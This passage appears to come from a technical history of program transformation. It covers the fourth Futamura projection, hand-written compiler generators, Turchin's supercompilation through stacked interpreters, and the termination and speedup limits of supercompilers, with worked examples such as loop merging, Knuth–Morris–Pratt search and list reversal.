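The first line shows that `cogen(spec₂)` turns a program p into a generator of specialized versions of p, and the second shows that these are the versions spec₂ would have produced. So `cogen(spec₂)` is a new compiler generator that specializes programs as spec₂ does, obtained without applying spec₂ to itself. This construction is the fourth Futamura projection. If spec₂ is the old specializer, `cogen` only reproduces itself.

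In *An experiment with the fourth Futamura projection*, Glück performed the projection with Unmix, a partial evaluator by Sergei Romanenko of Moscow. Unmix converted two partial evaluators for a simple flowchart language into compiler generators. One made its decisions during specialization, the approach that had failed in the first versions of Mix.

Glück then looked for a way to reach the result of the third projection without applying a specializer to itself. Start with any existing compiler generator g₀ and apply it to a new specializer, then apply each result to that specializer again:

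```
g₁ = g₀(spec)     so  g₁(p)(x) = spec(p, x)
g₂ = g₁(spec)     so  g₂(p) = spec(spec, p)
g₃ = g₂(spec)     =   spec(spec, spec)
```

After three steps, the text of the resulting compiler generator no longer depends on the starting generator, g₀. In *Bootstrapping Compiler Generators from Partial Evaluators*, Glück (2012) used this method to reproduce exactly the compiler generator that Carsten Gomard and Jones had made by double self-application in 1991. The method took 82 to 94 milliseconds, depending on the starting generator, compared with 171 for the third projection. One can also stop early, since generators from the second step ran at practically the same speed as those from the third, though they could be twice as large. The first step works even for specializers that can't process themselves.

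The method needs a g₀ to begin with, and if no third projection has supplied one, somebody has to write it.

### Writing the generator by hand

Many researchers had come to prefer writing compiler generators by hand. The Linköping group had done so because nobody could produce one automatically. That reason was gone by the 1990s, but binding-time analysis had also made hand-writing much easier. To turn the annotated interpreter into a compiler, one keeps each S operation and replaces each D operation with an instruction to write that operation out. The compiler also has to record the values of `k` it has already handled. A compiler generator mostly makes this replacement mechanically, with one rule for each construct of the language.

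Thiemann's *Cogen in Six Lines* (1996) showed how short a hand-written compiler generator can be. *Combinators for program generation* replaces each construct of the annotated language with a ready-made function that performs the construct's specialization-time action, and the hand-written generator "becomes trivial".

Typed languages gave researchers a stronger reason to write generators by hand. A partial evaluator has to interpret the static parts of the programs it processes, which requires a universal type. Grobauer and Yang explain that this type, with all its tagging, often remains after self-application. A hand-written generator copies the static operations into the program it produces, which executes them directly, so the universal type is unnecessary.

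Researchers who wrote the generator by hand gave up an easy proof of correctness. If a partial evaluator is correct, so is everything derived from it by self-application, whereas a hand-written generator needs a separate and more difficult proof. Thiemann avoided much of this difficulty by deriving the generator from a specializer, and the combinator method also has a provably correct derivation.

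By 2011, according to the *Tutorial on Online Partial Evaluation*, researchers had largely abandoned Futamura's challenge of using partial evaluation to create an automatic compiler-compiler. Glück continued his experiments. The equations had also lost some of their practical importance, because a person who understood what spec(spec, spec) should look like could write it faster than they could build a specializer to produce it.

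## 1990–2017: Interpreters placed between a program and its supercompiler

In the Futamura projections, the interpreter is there to run programs written in its language, and the specializer must remove the overhead it adds. In 1993 Turchin published a method that inserts an interpreter between the supercompiler and a program that doesn't need one, giving the tower Scp > Int > F > D. He was surprised that such a seemingly trivial step made the supercompiler so much more powerful.

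In his explanation, the extra step changes what the supercompiler works on. When the supercompiler runs F directly, its configurations are calls of F with partly unknown arguments, and it can compare and generalize only those arguments. In the tower, the interpreter's argument describes every course that a computation of F could take. The supercompiler then compares and generalizes these courses, so it can change the algorithm more deeply.

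### Two loops that direct supercompilation leaves alone

The 1986 supercompiler could merge two passes over a string into one if each function released its output symbol by symbol. In the main example of 1993, both functions hold their output back until they have finished. The input *x* is a string of a's. Loop A turns each a into b, and loop B turns each b into c:

```
start:    y := empty;                               go to loop A
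loop A:   take a from x; add b to y;                repeat loop A
          or, if x is empty: x1 := y; y1 := empty;  go to loop B
loop B:   take b from x1; add c to y1;              repeat loop B
          or, if x1 is empty:                       the result is y1
```

For a string of *n* letters, each loop makes *n* passes, though a single loop that writes a c for every a would be enough. Direct supercompilation does not find that single loop. As with the `Collect` function of 1986, the supercompiler has to generalize the growing string, here *y*, and it outputs the original algorithm.

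### Computation histories as data

Turchin called a piece of computation history a walk. The shortest walks describe one step of the Refal machine. They begin with contractions, which test a variable and take it apart, and end with assignments, which give variables new values. For loop A on its own there are two:

```
A     =  take a from x; add b to y
stop  =  x is empty; the result is y
```

A walk grammar defines which steps can follow which. Here, each A returns the machine to the state it was in before, where it can do A again or stop. The grammar therefore generates the histories `stop`, `A stop`, `A A stop` and so on. The regular expression for these is `A* stop`, where the star means zero or more repetitions.

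The interpreter takes this expression together with an input and finds the history that the input would produce. Suppose *x* is aa and *y* is empty:

| History | Outcome |
|---|---|
| `stop` | Impossible, because *x* is not empty |
| `A stop` | Impossible, because one a is left |
| `A A stop` | The result is bb |
| `A A A stop` | Impossible, because there is no third a |

Turchin called an assignment to a variable followed by a contraction of the same variable a clash. For example, assigning aa to *x* and then taking an a from it leaves a single a. Joining walks only schedules operations, and the interpreter does the computing when it resolves clashes. If it cannot resolve a clash, the whole history is impossible.

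The histories of the two-loop program have the form `start A* middle B* end`, where `middle` is the transition between the loops. This expression covers many histories that no input could produce. A history is possible only if both loops run the same number of times, but the grammar does not enforce this. For example, if loop A runs once and loop B not at all, *x1* holds a b when `end` requires it to be empty.

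An ordinary interpreter would go through a history from beginning to end. Turchin allowed his to start from either side of a loop:

```
left unwinding:    A*  =  A A*  +  nothing
right unwinding:   A*  =  A* A  +  nothing
```

The plus sign separates alternatives. Left unwinding splits off the first pass through the loop, and right unwinding splits off the last so that the interpreter can work backwards from the result. Turchin advised choosing whichever unwinding produces clashes.

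Turchin confined the method to flat Refal, in which the right side of a sentence contains at most one function call. Walk grammars for such programs always reduce to regular expressions. He argued that the restriction loses no generality, since one can write a universal Turing machine in flat Refal and so reduce any program to that form. This is true in theory, but a program recast as input for a simulated Turing machine would be much harder to improve. The symbol-by-symbol program that direct supercompilation handles easily is not flat.

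### Two kinds of unknown

The interpreter receives the text of F as data, including variables such as *x*. Its user may also want to leave F's input unspecified, which requires another kind of variable.

Instead of encoding the text in metacode, Turchin used metavariables for the unspecified input and marked them with a sign, as in *#x*. To transform loop A for any input, one supercompiles this call:

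```
Int( x := #x;  y := #y;  A* stop )
```

Left unwinding puts `x := #x` before `take a from x`. When the interpreter runs, *#x* is a definite string, so the interpreter can resolve the clash. The supercompiler has no such string, so it creates a branch, and the new program tests whether *#x* begins with a. If it does, the call after the step is the same as before, except that *#y* has an extra b at the end. This is a special case of the original call, so the supercompiler folds. In the other branch, *#x* is empty and the program exits with the result *#y*. The new program is loop A again, written in metavariables.

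Turchin included this derivation to check that the method could reproduce a program that needed no change. It also shows how metavariables make calculation by hand easier, because the original text stays readable. However, the language then needs a potentially unlimited supply of new kinds of variable, and which of them count as unknown depends on the current level. The finished program also needs converting back to ordinary variables.

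### The merger in three rounds

For the two loops, the order of unwinding turned out to be decisive. Unwinding one loop at a time from the left returns the original program. Turchin therefore unwound both at once, which gives four cases: both loops have another pass to make, only A does, only B does, or neither does. Supercompiling the interpreter with these cases produced the following program, here in ordinary variables:

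```
start:    y, y2 and y1 := empty;                      go to main
main:     take a from x; add b to y, b to y2, c to y1;   repeat main
          or take a from x;                           go to only A
          or, if x is empty:                          go to only B
          or, if x is empty and y = y2:               the result is y1
only A:   take a from x; add b to y;                  repeat only A
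          or, if x is empty and y b = y2:             the result is y1
only B:   add b to y2 and c to y1;                    repeat only B
          or, if y = y2 b:                            the result is y1 c
```

This program looks much worse than the original. It is non-deterministic, meaning that it allows several next steps without specifying which to take. The strings *y* and *y2* only count the passes through the two original loops, so that the program can compare them at the end. The loops `only A` and `only B` can never produce a result, because they start with equal counters and then increase only one. But the original loops have been merged, since `main` now takes an a from the input and adds a c to the output in a single pass.

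Turchin then applied the same method to this program. He took the histories that pass through `only A` and unwound their loops from the right. The supercompiled program had loops but no line that delivered a result, which proved that no such history could finish. The same calculation disposed of `only B`. Right unwinding of the main loop then removed both counters:

```
start:    x2 and y1 := empty;                           go to main
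main:     put a in front of x2 and c in front of y1;    repeat main
          or, if x = x2:                                the result is y1
```

Turchin had removed two unnecessary variables but introduced *x2*. The program now guesses the input by building longer and longer strings of a's, each with a matching string of c's. It may stop when its guess equals the input, but nothing forces it to, so a run could go on forever. If it compares the strings on every pass, an input of 100 letters takes 5,050 letter comparisons, and the work grows with the square of the length.

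In the third round he again unwound from the right. The last pass puts an a in front of *x2*, and the program then compares the result with the input. This is possible only if the input begins with a, so the test can take that letter from the input directly:

```
start:    y1 := empty;                     go to main
main:     take a from x; add c to y1;      repeat main
          or, if x is empty:               the result is y1
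```

This is the single loop Turchin wanted. The third round can save far more when there is more to guess. Turchin gave the example of a program that adds either an a or a b to its guess at each step and writes the opposite letter to the output. A sequential search may have to go through all 1,048,576 strings of 20 such letters. The transformed program reads the input once and swaps the letters.

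### Running a function backwards

Turchin's second use of the method was to invert functions. If *y* starts out empty, loop A turns aaa into bbb, and its inverse should turn bbb into aaa. Turchin added a condition to the end of the histories, requiring the result to equal a given string, *#y*. The interpreter then had to output the value of *x* that leads to that result. Because the known string was at the end, right unwinding produced the clashes. The supercompiler returned a loop that takes a b from the end of *#y* and puts an a in front of its answer.

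In the 1982 experiments, Turchin's group had to write a test for equality before the supercompiler could solve an equation. Here the condition on the result replaces that test. If the starting value of *y* is also unknown, an output no longer determines the input. The result bb can come from two a's with *y* empty, from one a with *y* equal to b, or from no a's with *y* equal to bb. The inverted program is non-deterministic and can produce each of these pairs. Turchin noted that Alexander Romanenko had developed a similar way of inverting Refal programs in 1991, without connecting it directly to a supercompiler.

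### What the repetition proved

Turchin pointed out that each round had improved the output of the previous one. Most optimization methods are idempotent, meaning that a second application leaves the program essentially unchanged, and he counted direct supercompilation among them. He attributed the difference to the metasystem transition between rounds, since direct supercompilation works on the same function every time, whereas in his method the supercompiler works on an interpreter of the previous round's output.

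However, Turchin never used more than three levels: the function, the interpreter and the supercompiler. After each round, he rewrote the new program in ordinary variables and put it back at the bottom level. The improvement would probably have ended with the third round, because the final program is loop A with c in place of b and an empty starting value for *y1*, and the method returns loop A unchanged.

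He left open whether a second interpreter would increase the power further, as in Scp > Int2 > Int1 > F > D. The first interpreter had increased it greatly, so he reasoned that treating that interpreter as the new F and placing another above it might do so again. But he owed his success to a "clever" interpreter, and applying the same cleverness to itself might add nothing. He still thought it possible to gain power just by writing out the next formula, without developing new programs. If that failed, people could improve the interpreter at each level, for example by using the fact that Int2 would only have to interpret Int1.

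The example suggests that the improvement came from clever rules in the interpreter rather than from the extra level itself. An interpreter that only followed the program from left to right would have given back the original two loops. The merger came entirely from rules that Turchin had put into the interpreter, such as unwinding from the right and unwinding two loops together. The extra level let him use these rules without changing the supercompiler, and the result is equivalent to the original program as long as the interpreter is correct. That is a good reason to add one interpreter, but it gives no reason to expect a second to help unless someone gives it rules of its own. Glück and Jørgensen's stronger specializers also got their extra power from what people had written into the interpreters.

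It is also uncertain how much of the work a machine could have done. Turchin did all the derivations by hand. He did not define the strategy formally, but gave two principles: look for clashes, and look for a remainder of the same form as the starting expression. Both principles allow unwinding the two loops together, but they don't clearly require it, and he introduced that step with the merger already in mind. He was confident that a program following the principles could handle all his examples, but said that only writing the program would prove it.

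### A supercompiler that could process itself

Turchin's group was meanwhile working on the other kind of tower, in which a supercompiler processes a supercompiler. In February 1996, twelve years after the partial evaluator Mix had processed its own text, Andrei Nemytykh, Victoria Pinchuk and Turchin presented the first model of a self-applicable supercompiler at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

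They attributed the difficulty to the more complex logic of supercompilation. Unlike the finished Mix, a supercompiler makes its decisions while it runs, by comparing each new configuration with earlier ones. When another copy processes the supercompiler without being given the program to be transformed, those configurations are largely unknown, and so are the results of the comparisons.

The new model had three features that made self-application possible:

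- It accepted only flat Refal. With no calls inside other calls, a configuration is much simpler to represent and compare.
- It carried out driving as a transformation of pattern-matching graphs, the flow charts of contractions and assignments that Turchin had used in 1993.
- It made "metasystem jumps". Normally the outer supercompiler simulates each step of the inner one. If all the data for a step are available, it can jump down a level and let the machine compute the answer directly, which avoids the cost of simulation.

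At the same seminar, Michael Sperber reported self-applying a realistic partial evaluator that also made decisions as it ran. He had to make some of these decisions beforehand, using an analysis that classified values as static, dynamic or unknown.

The interpreter of 1993 was meant to change the supercompiler's output. Self-application can only make a supercompiler faster, so it doesn't answer Turchin's question about a second interpreter.

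### Checking protocols through an interpreter

In *Verification of Programs via Intermediate Interpretation*, Lisitsa and Nemytykh (2017) implemented the tower Scp > Int > F > D. They used SCP4, a supercompiler for Refal that Nemytykh had developed under Turchin's supervision, to try to prove that certain programs could never return `False`.

The programs model cache coherence protocols. In a computer with several processors, each processor can keep its own copy of a piece of memory in a cache. The protocol has to prevent these copies from contradicting each other. Lisitsa and Nemytykh's running example, Synapse N+1, keeps three counts: caches with no usable copy (invalid), with an up-to-date copy (valid), and with a copy that the processor has changed (dirty). At the start, all caches are invalid, and there may be any number of them. Three events change the counts:

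| Event | Condition | New dirty | New valid | New invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read without a usable copy | invalid ≥ 1 | 0 | valid + 1 | invalid + dirty − 1 |
| Write to a valid copy | valid ≥ 1 | 1 | 0 | invalid + dirty + valid − 1 |
| Write without a usable copy | invalid ≥ 1 | 1 | 0 | invalid + dirty + valid − 1 |

The protocol is unsafe if it can reach a state with two dirty caches, or with both a dirty and a valid cache. The model takes a list of events and an initial number of caches, applies the events in order, and returns `False` if the final state is unsafe and `True` if it is safe. With both inputs unknown, supercompilation covers every sequence of events for every number of caches. If `False` does not occur in the residual program, no sequence leads to an unsafe state. The residual program may accept more inputs than the original, but this cannot hide an unsafe state.

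A person can confirm the result from the table, since every event in it leaves either no dirty cache, or one dirty cache and no valid ones. SCP4 had proved it directly in earlier work. In the new experiment, SCP4 received an interpreter whose fixed input was the protocol model. The interpreter has 31 rules, and the model has 11. For each step of the model, the interpreter performs many steps of its own, such as finding the right function and matching a pattern piece by piece.

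These small steps could easily have made the proof fail. SCP4 generalizes when a configuration looks like a larger version of an earlier one, and the interpreter produces long series of similar configurations. If SCP4 had generalized two of them in the middle of a step, it could have lost information about which rule of the model the interpreter was applying, and the residual program might then have kept branches that return `False`.

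Lisitsa and Nemytykh proved that this does not happen under the strategy they used, provided that no variable occurs twice in a pattern of the interpreted program. SCP4 stops driving only if two tests both succeed, one comparing the function calls waiting to complete and the other comparing their arguments. As the interpreter matches a pattern, it removes one piece at a time, so the part still to match always gets smaller. A later configuration therefore cannot count as a grown version of an earlier one until the interpreter has finished the step.

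SCP4 verified the whole series of protocols in this way, including MESI, MOESI, DEC Firefly and IEEE Futurebus+. It also verified versions written in WHILE, a small imperative language by Neil Jones, through an interpreter for that language. The main practical benefit was that a supercompiler for Refal could now check models not written in Refal. De Angelis and colleagues had previously taken a similar approach to C-like programs with tools from logic programming, but they also relied on external solvers for arithmetic, which SCP4 did not need.

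Some models required a second supercompilation of the residual program, this time without an interpreter, and none required a third. Direct supercompilation can therefore achieve something when applied to a supercompiler's output, which qualifies Turchin's statement that it is idempotent.

The experiments gave no evidence that the interpreter made SCP4 more powerful. SCP4 had already verified the same series of protocols without an interpreter, and adding one made the task harder. This would be expected if the 1993 gain came from that interpreter's special rules, since the 2017 interpreter ran programs in their normal order. Lisitsa and Nemytykh suggested that their interpreted models might be more useful as new challenges for program transformers than for verifying protocols. They also described the transformation processes as huge and in need of further study.

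Less evidence is available for towers with two interpreters. The GitHub bibliography *supercompilation-resources*, by etiamz, lists a 2002 work by Korlyukov and Nemytykh on the supercompilation of double interpretation, with a subtitle about turning an hour of machine time into a second. That would be a speedup of 3,600 times, or 60 times for each interpreter if both contributed equally, which is not far from the 40 times that Turchin's group had measured for a single interpreter. Such a figure shows how much overhead a supercompiler can remove from a program that runs under two interpreters, but answering Turchin's question would require finding a transformation that succeeds with two interpreters and fails with one. Klyuchnikov and Romanenko later tried a different kind of tower, in which the additional levels are supercompilers.

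## 1993–2021: Proofs of termination, a limit on speedup, and ways past it

Turchin's papers tied supercompilation to the details of Refal and had not settled what a single supercompiler can do, which one must know to judge what an extra level adds. In 1993 Robert Glück and Andrei Klimov defined driving for a very small functional language. Sørensen, Glück and Jones (1996), in *A positive supercompiler*, then stated it for a more ordinary language in eight rules. Five of these are the rules by which the language normally runs. The other three cover unknown values, and in two of them the supercompiler writes a test into the new program and continues along each branch.

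They called their supercompiler "positive" because it records information only when such a test succeeds. If the program compares an unknown letter *s* with A, the supercompiler replaces *s* with A in the branch where the test succeeds and records nothing in the other branch. Turchin's supercompiler also kept track of what a variable could not be.

Their language evaluates outer calls first, and the supercompiler develops calls in the same order. The residual program therefore terminates on exactly the same inputs as the original, which was not always true of the programs Turchin's supercompiler produced.

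### When to stop

This first version folded only when an expression came back unchanged, apart from the names of its variables, so it could run forever. Glück and Sørensen completed it with a whistle and a method of generalization. Their supercompiler builds a tree of expressions as follows:

```
start with a tree that holds only the initial expression
while the tree has an unfinished leaf N:
   if no expression above N on its branch sets off the whistle:
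      unfold:      carry out one step on N and attach the results below it
   otherwise, take an expression M that does:
      fold:        if N is a special case of M, draw an arrow from N back to M
      split:       if N and M have no outer structure in common, take N apart
      generalize:  otherwise, replace M by an expression that covers both,
                   and delete everything below M
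```

Turchin's factorial example needs the split, because its second configuration is a multiplication and its first is not.

The whistle is a relation called homeomorphic embedding. Roughly, M embeds in N if crossing out parts of N would leave M. Three rules define this exactly:

- **Variable.** Any variable embeds in any variable.
- **Diving.** M embeds in h(N₁, …, Nₙ) if it embeds in at least one of N₁, …, Nₙ.
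- **Coupling.** h(M₁, …, Mₙ) embeds in h(N₁, …, Nₙ) if each Mᵢ embeds in the corresponding Nᵢ.

| Earlier expression | Later expression | Whistle? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | a(b) | Yes | Diving past a |
| c(b) | c(a(b)) | Yes | Coupling on c, then diving past a |
| d(b, b) | d(a(b), a(b)) | Yes | Coupling on d, then diving in both places |
| a(c(b)) | c(b) | No | The later expression is smaller |
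| a(c(b)) | c(a(b)) | No | The symbols are the same, but the order is different |
| a(c(b)) | a(a(a(b))) | No | The later expression has no c |

When the supercompiler generalizes, it should lose as little information as possible. Glück and Sørensen use the most specific generalization, which keeps whatever the two expressions share and puts variables where they differ. For c(b) and c(a(b)) this is c(x). For d(b, b) and d(a(b), a(b)) it is d(x, x), which preserves the equality of the two arguments, while d(x, y) would lose it. In this language, unlike in Refal, any two expressions have exactly one most specific generalization, apart from the choice of variable names.

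The proof that the process ends relies on Kruskal's tree theorem from combinatorics, which states that in any infinite sequence of expressions built from finitely many symbols, some earlier expression embeds in a later one. The theorem applies because driving uses only the function names and constructors of the original program. If the tree grew forever, it would have an infinite branch, because each expression has only finitely many children, but by the theorem the whistle would go off on that branch. Generalization deletes part of the tree and starts again, but each time it replaces an expression with a strictly more general one, which can happen only finitely often. The theorem gives no useful estimate of how long the process takes.

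Turchin described his own test in 1986 and later supported it with a semi-formal proof. The test ignores the data and compares only the stacks of waiting function calls. It stops driving if a later stack has the same top and the same untouched bottom as an earlier one, with extra calls in between. *Turchin's Relation for Call-by-Name Computations* (Nepeivoda, 2016) proved formally that the test also catches every endless computation in a lazy language, and gave an example in which it led to a shorter and faster program than embedding did.

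Both tests sometimes stop a branch that would have ended by itself. No test can pick out exactly the endless branches, because the problem is undecidable. Nepeivoda notes that most supercompilers are designed to guarantee termination, even if they sometimes stop too early.

An early stop can ruin the result, as an example from Glück and Sørensen shows. Below, `[]` is the empty list and `x:xs` is a list with first element `x`:

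```
append([], ys)     =  ys
append(x:xs, ys)   =  x : append(xs, ys)
```

The initial expression is `append(append(xs, ys), xs)`, which strings together `xs`, `ys` and `xs` again. If `xs` has the form `x1:xs1`, the inner call produces its first element and the expression becomes

```
append(x1 : append(xs1, ys), x1:xs1)
```

The initial expression already embeds in this one. Generalizing now would separate the two calls of `append`, and the new program would go through the first list twice, like the old one. Glück and Sørensen avoid this with an optional refinement, which applies the whistle only where the next step depends on an unknown value. The outer call can take its next step at once, so driving continues to

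```
x1 : append(append(xs1, ys), x1:xs1)
```

The part after `x1` now sets off the whistle, but it isn't a special case of the initial expression, in which the first and last lists are the same. The most specific generalization of the two expressions is `append(append(xs, ys), zs)`, and driving it leads to a fold. The new program copies each element once and calls a second function when the first list runs out. With three elements in `xs` and two in `ys`, it makes 7 function calls instead of 10.

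The refinement weakens the guarantee, because the supercompiler can follow a loop forever if the loop never looks at unknown data. Glück and Sørensen mention that researchers in partial evaluation considered this risk worth taking.

### From naive search to Knuth–Morris–Pratt

Researchers tested the power of a program transformer by giving it a naive program and checking whether it produced a well-known efficient one. The most popular test was searching for a pattern in a string. The naive program compares the pattern with the string letter by letter. If two letters differ, it drops the first letter of the string and starts again from the beginning of the pattern.

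This repeats work. Suppose the pattern is AAB and the string begins with AAA. The first two letters match and the third does not, so the program starts again at the second letter. It then compares the string's second and third letters with the pattern's two A's, though it has already read both. In 1977 Donald Knuth, James Morris and Vaughan Pratt published an algorithm that avoids this repetition. It first works out from the pattern how far to shift it after each possible mismatch, then reads the string once from left to right.

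Sørensen and colleagues applied the positive supercompiler to the naive program with AAB as the pattern and the string unknown. When the first two comparisons succeed, the supercompiler puts A in place of each of the first two letters. If the third letter is not B, the expression for starting again still contains those A's. The supercompiler can therefore compare the pattern's first A with the string's second letter itself, and the new program has to compare only the pattern's second A with the third letter. If that comparison succeeds, two A's have matched again, and the supercompiler folds back to the expression it had at that point before. In essence, the new program has three states:

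```
nothing matched:   A → A matched;               other letter → nothing matched
A matched:         A → AA matched;              other letter → nothing matched
AA matched:        B → found;  A → AA matched;  other letter → nothing matched
```

This is the search that Knuth, Morris and Pratt's method would perform for AAB. The positive supercompiler's actual output is slightly worse. In the last two states it tests some letters for A twice, because the supercompiler keeps no record that the first test failed. Turchin's supercompiler does keep that record and produces the optimal program.

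The advantage over the naive search grows with the pattern. The next table counts comparisons of letters on a string of 100 A's, which contains none of the patterns:

| Pattern | Naive search | Supercompiled search |
|---|---|---|
| AAB | 296 | 198 |
| Nine A's, then B | 919 | 191 |
| Nineteen A's, then B | 1,639 | 181 |

A partial evaluator given the same text produces only the naive search with the pattern written into it. It works with known values, and the letters of the string are unknown. When a letter matches A, it doesn't use the fact that the letter must be A. In 1989 Charles Consel and Olivier Danvy rewrote the naive program so that it keeps the letters it has matched as separate data. Those letters equal letters of the known pattern, so a partial evaluator can use them to derive the efficient search. Rohde (2005), in *Formal Aspects of Polyvariant Specialization*, proved that specialization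 turns a rewritten program of this kind into the search phase of Knuth, Morris and Pratt's algorithm. The rewriting is a binding-time improvement, and whoever does it must already know which information matters.

Glück and Sørensen compared several methods on this test and on the removal of intermediate data, such as the list that the inner `append` builds:

| Method | What it uses from a test on unknown data | Passes the string test | Removes intermediate data |
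|---|---|---|---|
| Partial evaluation | Nothing | No | No |
| Deforestation | Nothing | No | Yes |
| Partial deduction, for Prolog | A successful match | Yes | No |
| Positive supercompilation | A successful match | Yes | Yes |
| Supercompilation with negative information | Success and failure | Yes | Yes |
| Futamura's generalized partial computation | Any logical condition | Yes | Yes |

Futamura's later method goes furthest, but it relies on a theorem prover to decide which branches are possible.

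### At most a constant factor

In a master's thesis of 1994, Sørensen proved that neither deforestation nor positive supercompilation can speed up a program by more than a constant factor. Let T(x) be the number of steps that the initial expression takes when its unknown input is x, and T′(x) the number that the residual program takes. Then there is a constant c such that

T(x) ≤ c · T′(x) for every x.

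The constant may depend on the program and the initial expression, including any known input it contains, but not on x. Researchers call this a linear speedup. Lars Ole Andersen and Carsten Gomard had proved a related result for partial evaluation in 1992.

The argument depends on the graph being finite, which means that the residual program has finitely many functions and finitely many paths from one function call to the next. Each path replaces a fixed number of the original program's steps. If c is the largest of these numbers, each call in the residual program does the work of at most c original steps. Longer input makes the residual program follow the paths more often but doesn't change c.

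None of Turchin's 1986 examples had shown a gain that grows with the input, and the theorem may explain why. His speedups of about 40 times for interpreted programs are compatible with the theorem, since the constant factor can be large.

The string search seems to break the limit, because the naive program can take time proportional to the length of the pattern times the length of the string, while Knuth, Morris and Pratt's search grows only with the string. The difference lies in the order of two phrases:

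- For every pattern there is a constant c such that searching any string of length *n* takes at most c · *n* steps.
- There is a constant c such that, for every pattern, searching any string of length *n* takes at most c · *n* steps.

The first statement is true of both programs, but the second is true only of the efficient one. For a fixed pattern, the speedup is therefore constant. On long strings of A's, the number of comparisons falls by a factor that approaches 1.5 for AAB, 5 for the ten-letter pattern and 10 for the twenty-letter pattern. Each factor is for a different initial expression.

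It also follows that the positive supercompiler could not have produced the general Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm, which takes the pattern as input. When the pattern is unknown, one constant would have to cover patterns of every length.

The limit has an exception, which Hamilton (2021), in *The Next 700 Program Transformers*, illustrates with this function:

```
f(0, y)      =  y
f(x+1, y)    =  f( f(x, x), f(x, x) )
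```

Starting from `f(x, x)`, a supercompiler reaches `f(f(x, x), f(x, x))`. This is the initial expression with `f(x, x)` in place of `x`. If the supercompiler recognizes that the two arguments are the same and uses one variable for both, the new program computes them only once:

```
g(0)      =  0
g(x+1)    =  g( g(x) )
```

For x = 10, the original program makes 3,070 function calls and the new one makes 21, and the gap grows exponentially with x. The constant-factor limit therefore applies only to supercompilers that do not merge identical expressions in this way. The exception matters little in practice, since Hamilton found very few useful programs that benefit from such merging.

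### Distillation

Turchin's stacked interpreters of 1993 were the first attempt to speed programs up by more than a constant factor. Hamilton, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, notes that they can achieve this. But Turchin had no automatic procedure, and his strategies may not terminate. In 2007 Hamilton introduced an automatic method called distillation.

The usual example reverses a list:

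```
reverse([])      =  []
reverse(x:xs)    =  append( reverse(xs), [x] )
```

To put each element at the end, `append` has to go through everything already reversed. Reversing 100 elements takes 5,151 function calls. A better program moves the elements one by one to the front of a second list and needs 102:

```
reverse(xs)        =  move(xs, [])
move([], ys)       =  ys
move(x:xs, ys)     =  move(xs, x:ys)
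```

Positive supercompilation doesn't help here. Driving the first program nests one `append` call inside another, then both inside a third, so the supercompiler has to generalize and ends up with much the same program. People usually derive the better version using the law `append(append(a, b), c) = append(a, append(b, c))`. Somebody has to think of that law, just as somebody has to think of the eurekas in Burstall and Darlington's method.

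Distillation doesn't need the law. Instead of comparing expressions, it first supercompiles them and then compares the resulting trees. Take two of the expressions that come up:

```
append(xs, [x])                  copy the elements of xs, then add x
append(append(xs, [x]), [y])     copy the elements of xs, then add x and y
```

The second expression has an extra call, but the two trees contain the same loop and differ only at the end, because supercompilation has already merged the two passes in the second one. Distillation keeps the loop and replaces the part that differs with a variable. The result is the program with the second list, where that variable is an extra parameter.

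Supercompiling the inner expressions saves a pass through the list, which by itself is only a constant-factor gain. But the saving occurs at every call of `reverse`, and the pass gets longer as the list does, so the total number of steps becomes proportional to *n* instead of *n*².

Hamilton extended this to a hierarchy with any number of levels. When an expression's next step is a function call, a transformer first runs the transformer from the level below on the expression. It then compares the resulting tree with those the lower-level transformer produced earlier, and folds or generalizes accordingly.

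| Level | Transformer | Upper limit on the speedup for input of size n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves the program unchanged | None |
| 1 | Positive supercompilation | A constant factor |
| 2 | Distillation | A factor proportional to n |
| 3 | Compares the results of distillation | A factor proportional to n² |
| k | Compares the results of level k − 1 | A factor proportional to nᵏ⁻¹ |

Hamilton proved that the transformer terminates at every level. The trees from the level below are finite, so they contain finitely many function names, and Kruskal's theorem applies again. The speedup limits likewise follow from Sørensen's argument. Between two calls of a function at one level, the program makes a constant number of calls to functions from the level below. If each of those calls can become faster by a factor of at most nᵏ⁻¹, the next level can gain at most another factor of n. Both results again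 assume that the transformer does not merge identical expressions.

These are upper limits, and they do not show that any program reaches them. List reversal shows that level 2 can do something level 1 cannot. Hamilton gives no such example for level 3, and reports that levels above 2 bring few further improvements in practice. He attributes this to programmers being unlikely to write programs inefficient enough to need them.

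That may be true of finished software, but Turchin wanted people to write short, easily verified definitions, and these can be very slow. For example, the obvious way to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum is to add up every stretch, which takes time proportional to *n*³, while a well-known algorithm takes time proportional to *n*. The speedup limit at level 3 would allow that improvement, but finding it requires ideas about sums and maxima that may not come from comparing trees.

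The running time also rises with each level, because each transformer has to run the one below it many times. Hamilton did not measure running times.

### Supercompilers that prove lemmas

Klyuchnikov and Romanenko, working at the Keldysh Institute in Moscow, built a hierarchy of supercompilers in which a higher one uses lower ones to check whether expressions are equivalent. When the whistle goes off, the higher supercompiler looks for an equivalent expression that would let it avoid generalizing. If a lower supercompiler turns two expressions into the same residual program, apart from variable names, they must compute the same thing. This check requires a supercompiler that preserves termination exactly, as theirs did.

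One of their examples proves that every natural number is even or odd. The functions count down in turns:

```
even(0)    =  True            odd(0)    =  False
even(x+1)  =  odd(x)          odd(x+1)  =  even(x)
```

The supercompiler begins with "even(m) or odd(m)", which always gives True. After the cases 0 and 1, it reaches the following expression for m = n + 2:

```
if even(n), then True, otherwise odd(n+2)
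```

This expression would be a special case of an earlier one if `n` stood in both places. An ordinary supercompiler generalizes by using two unrelated variables, so it loses the information that both numbers have the same parity. The residual program then contains a branch that returns False, although no input can reach it.

The higher supercompiler instead finds the lemma that, in this expression, `odd(n)` can take the place of `odd(n+2)`. Now it can fold, and the result is a program in which False does not occur:

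```
f(0)     =  True
f(1)     =  True
f(n+2)   =  f(n)
```

Replacing an expression with an equivalent one can still produce the same endless f(x) = f(x) as careless folding. David Sands had shown that an equivalent replacement is safe if it is also an improvement, meaning that it never needs more function calls than the original expression, whatever the surrounding program. Klyuchnikov and Romanenko checked this with the same lower supercompiler, which marks every place in a residual program where the expression it started from made a function call. If erasing some marks from the original expression's residual program gives the replacement's residual program, the replacement is an improvement.

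In the example, the search first found the equivalent expression "even(n) or odd(n)" itself. This expression takes two function calls for n = 0 and five for n = 1, while the one it would replace takes one and six. Since neither is always at least as good as the other, the supercompiler rejected this lemma and moved on to the one above.

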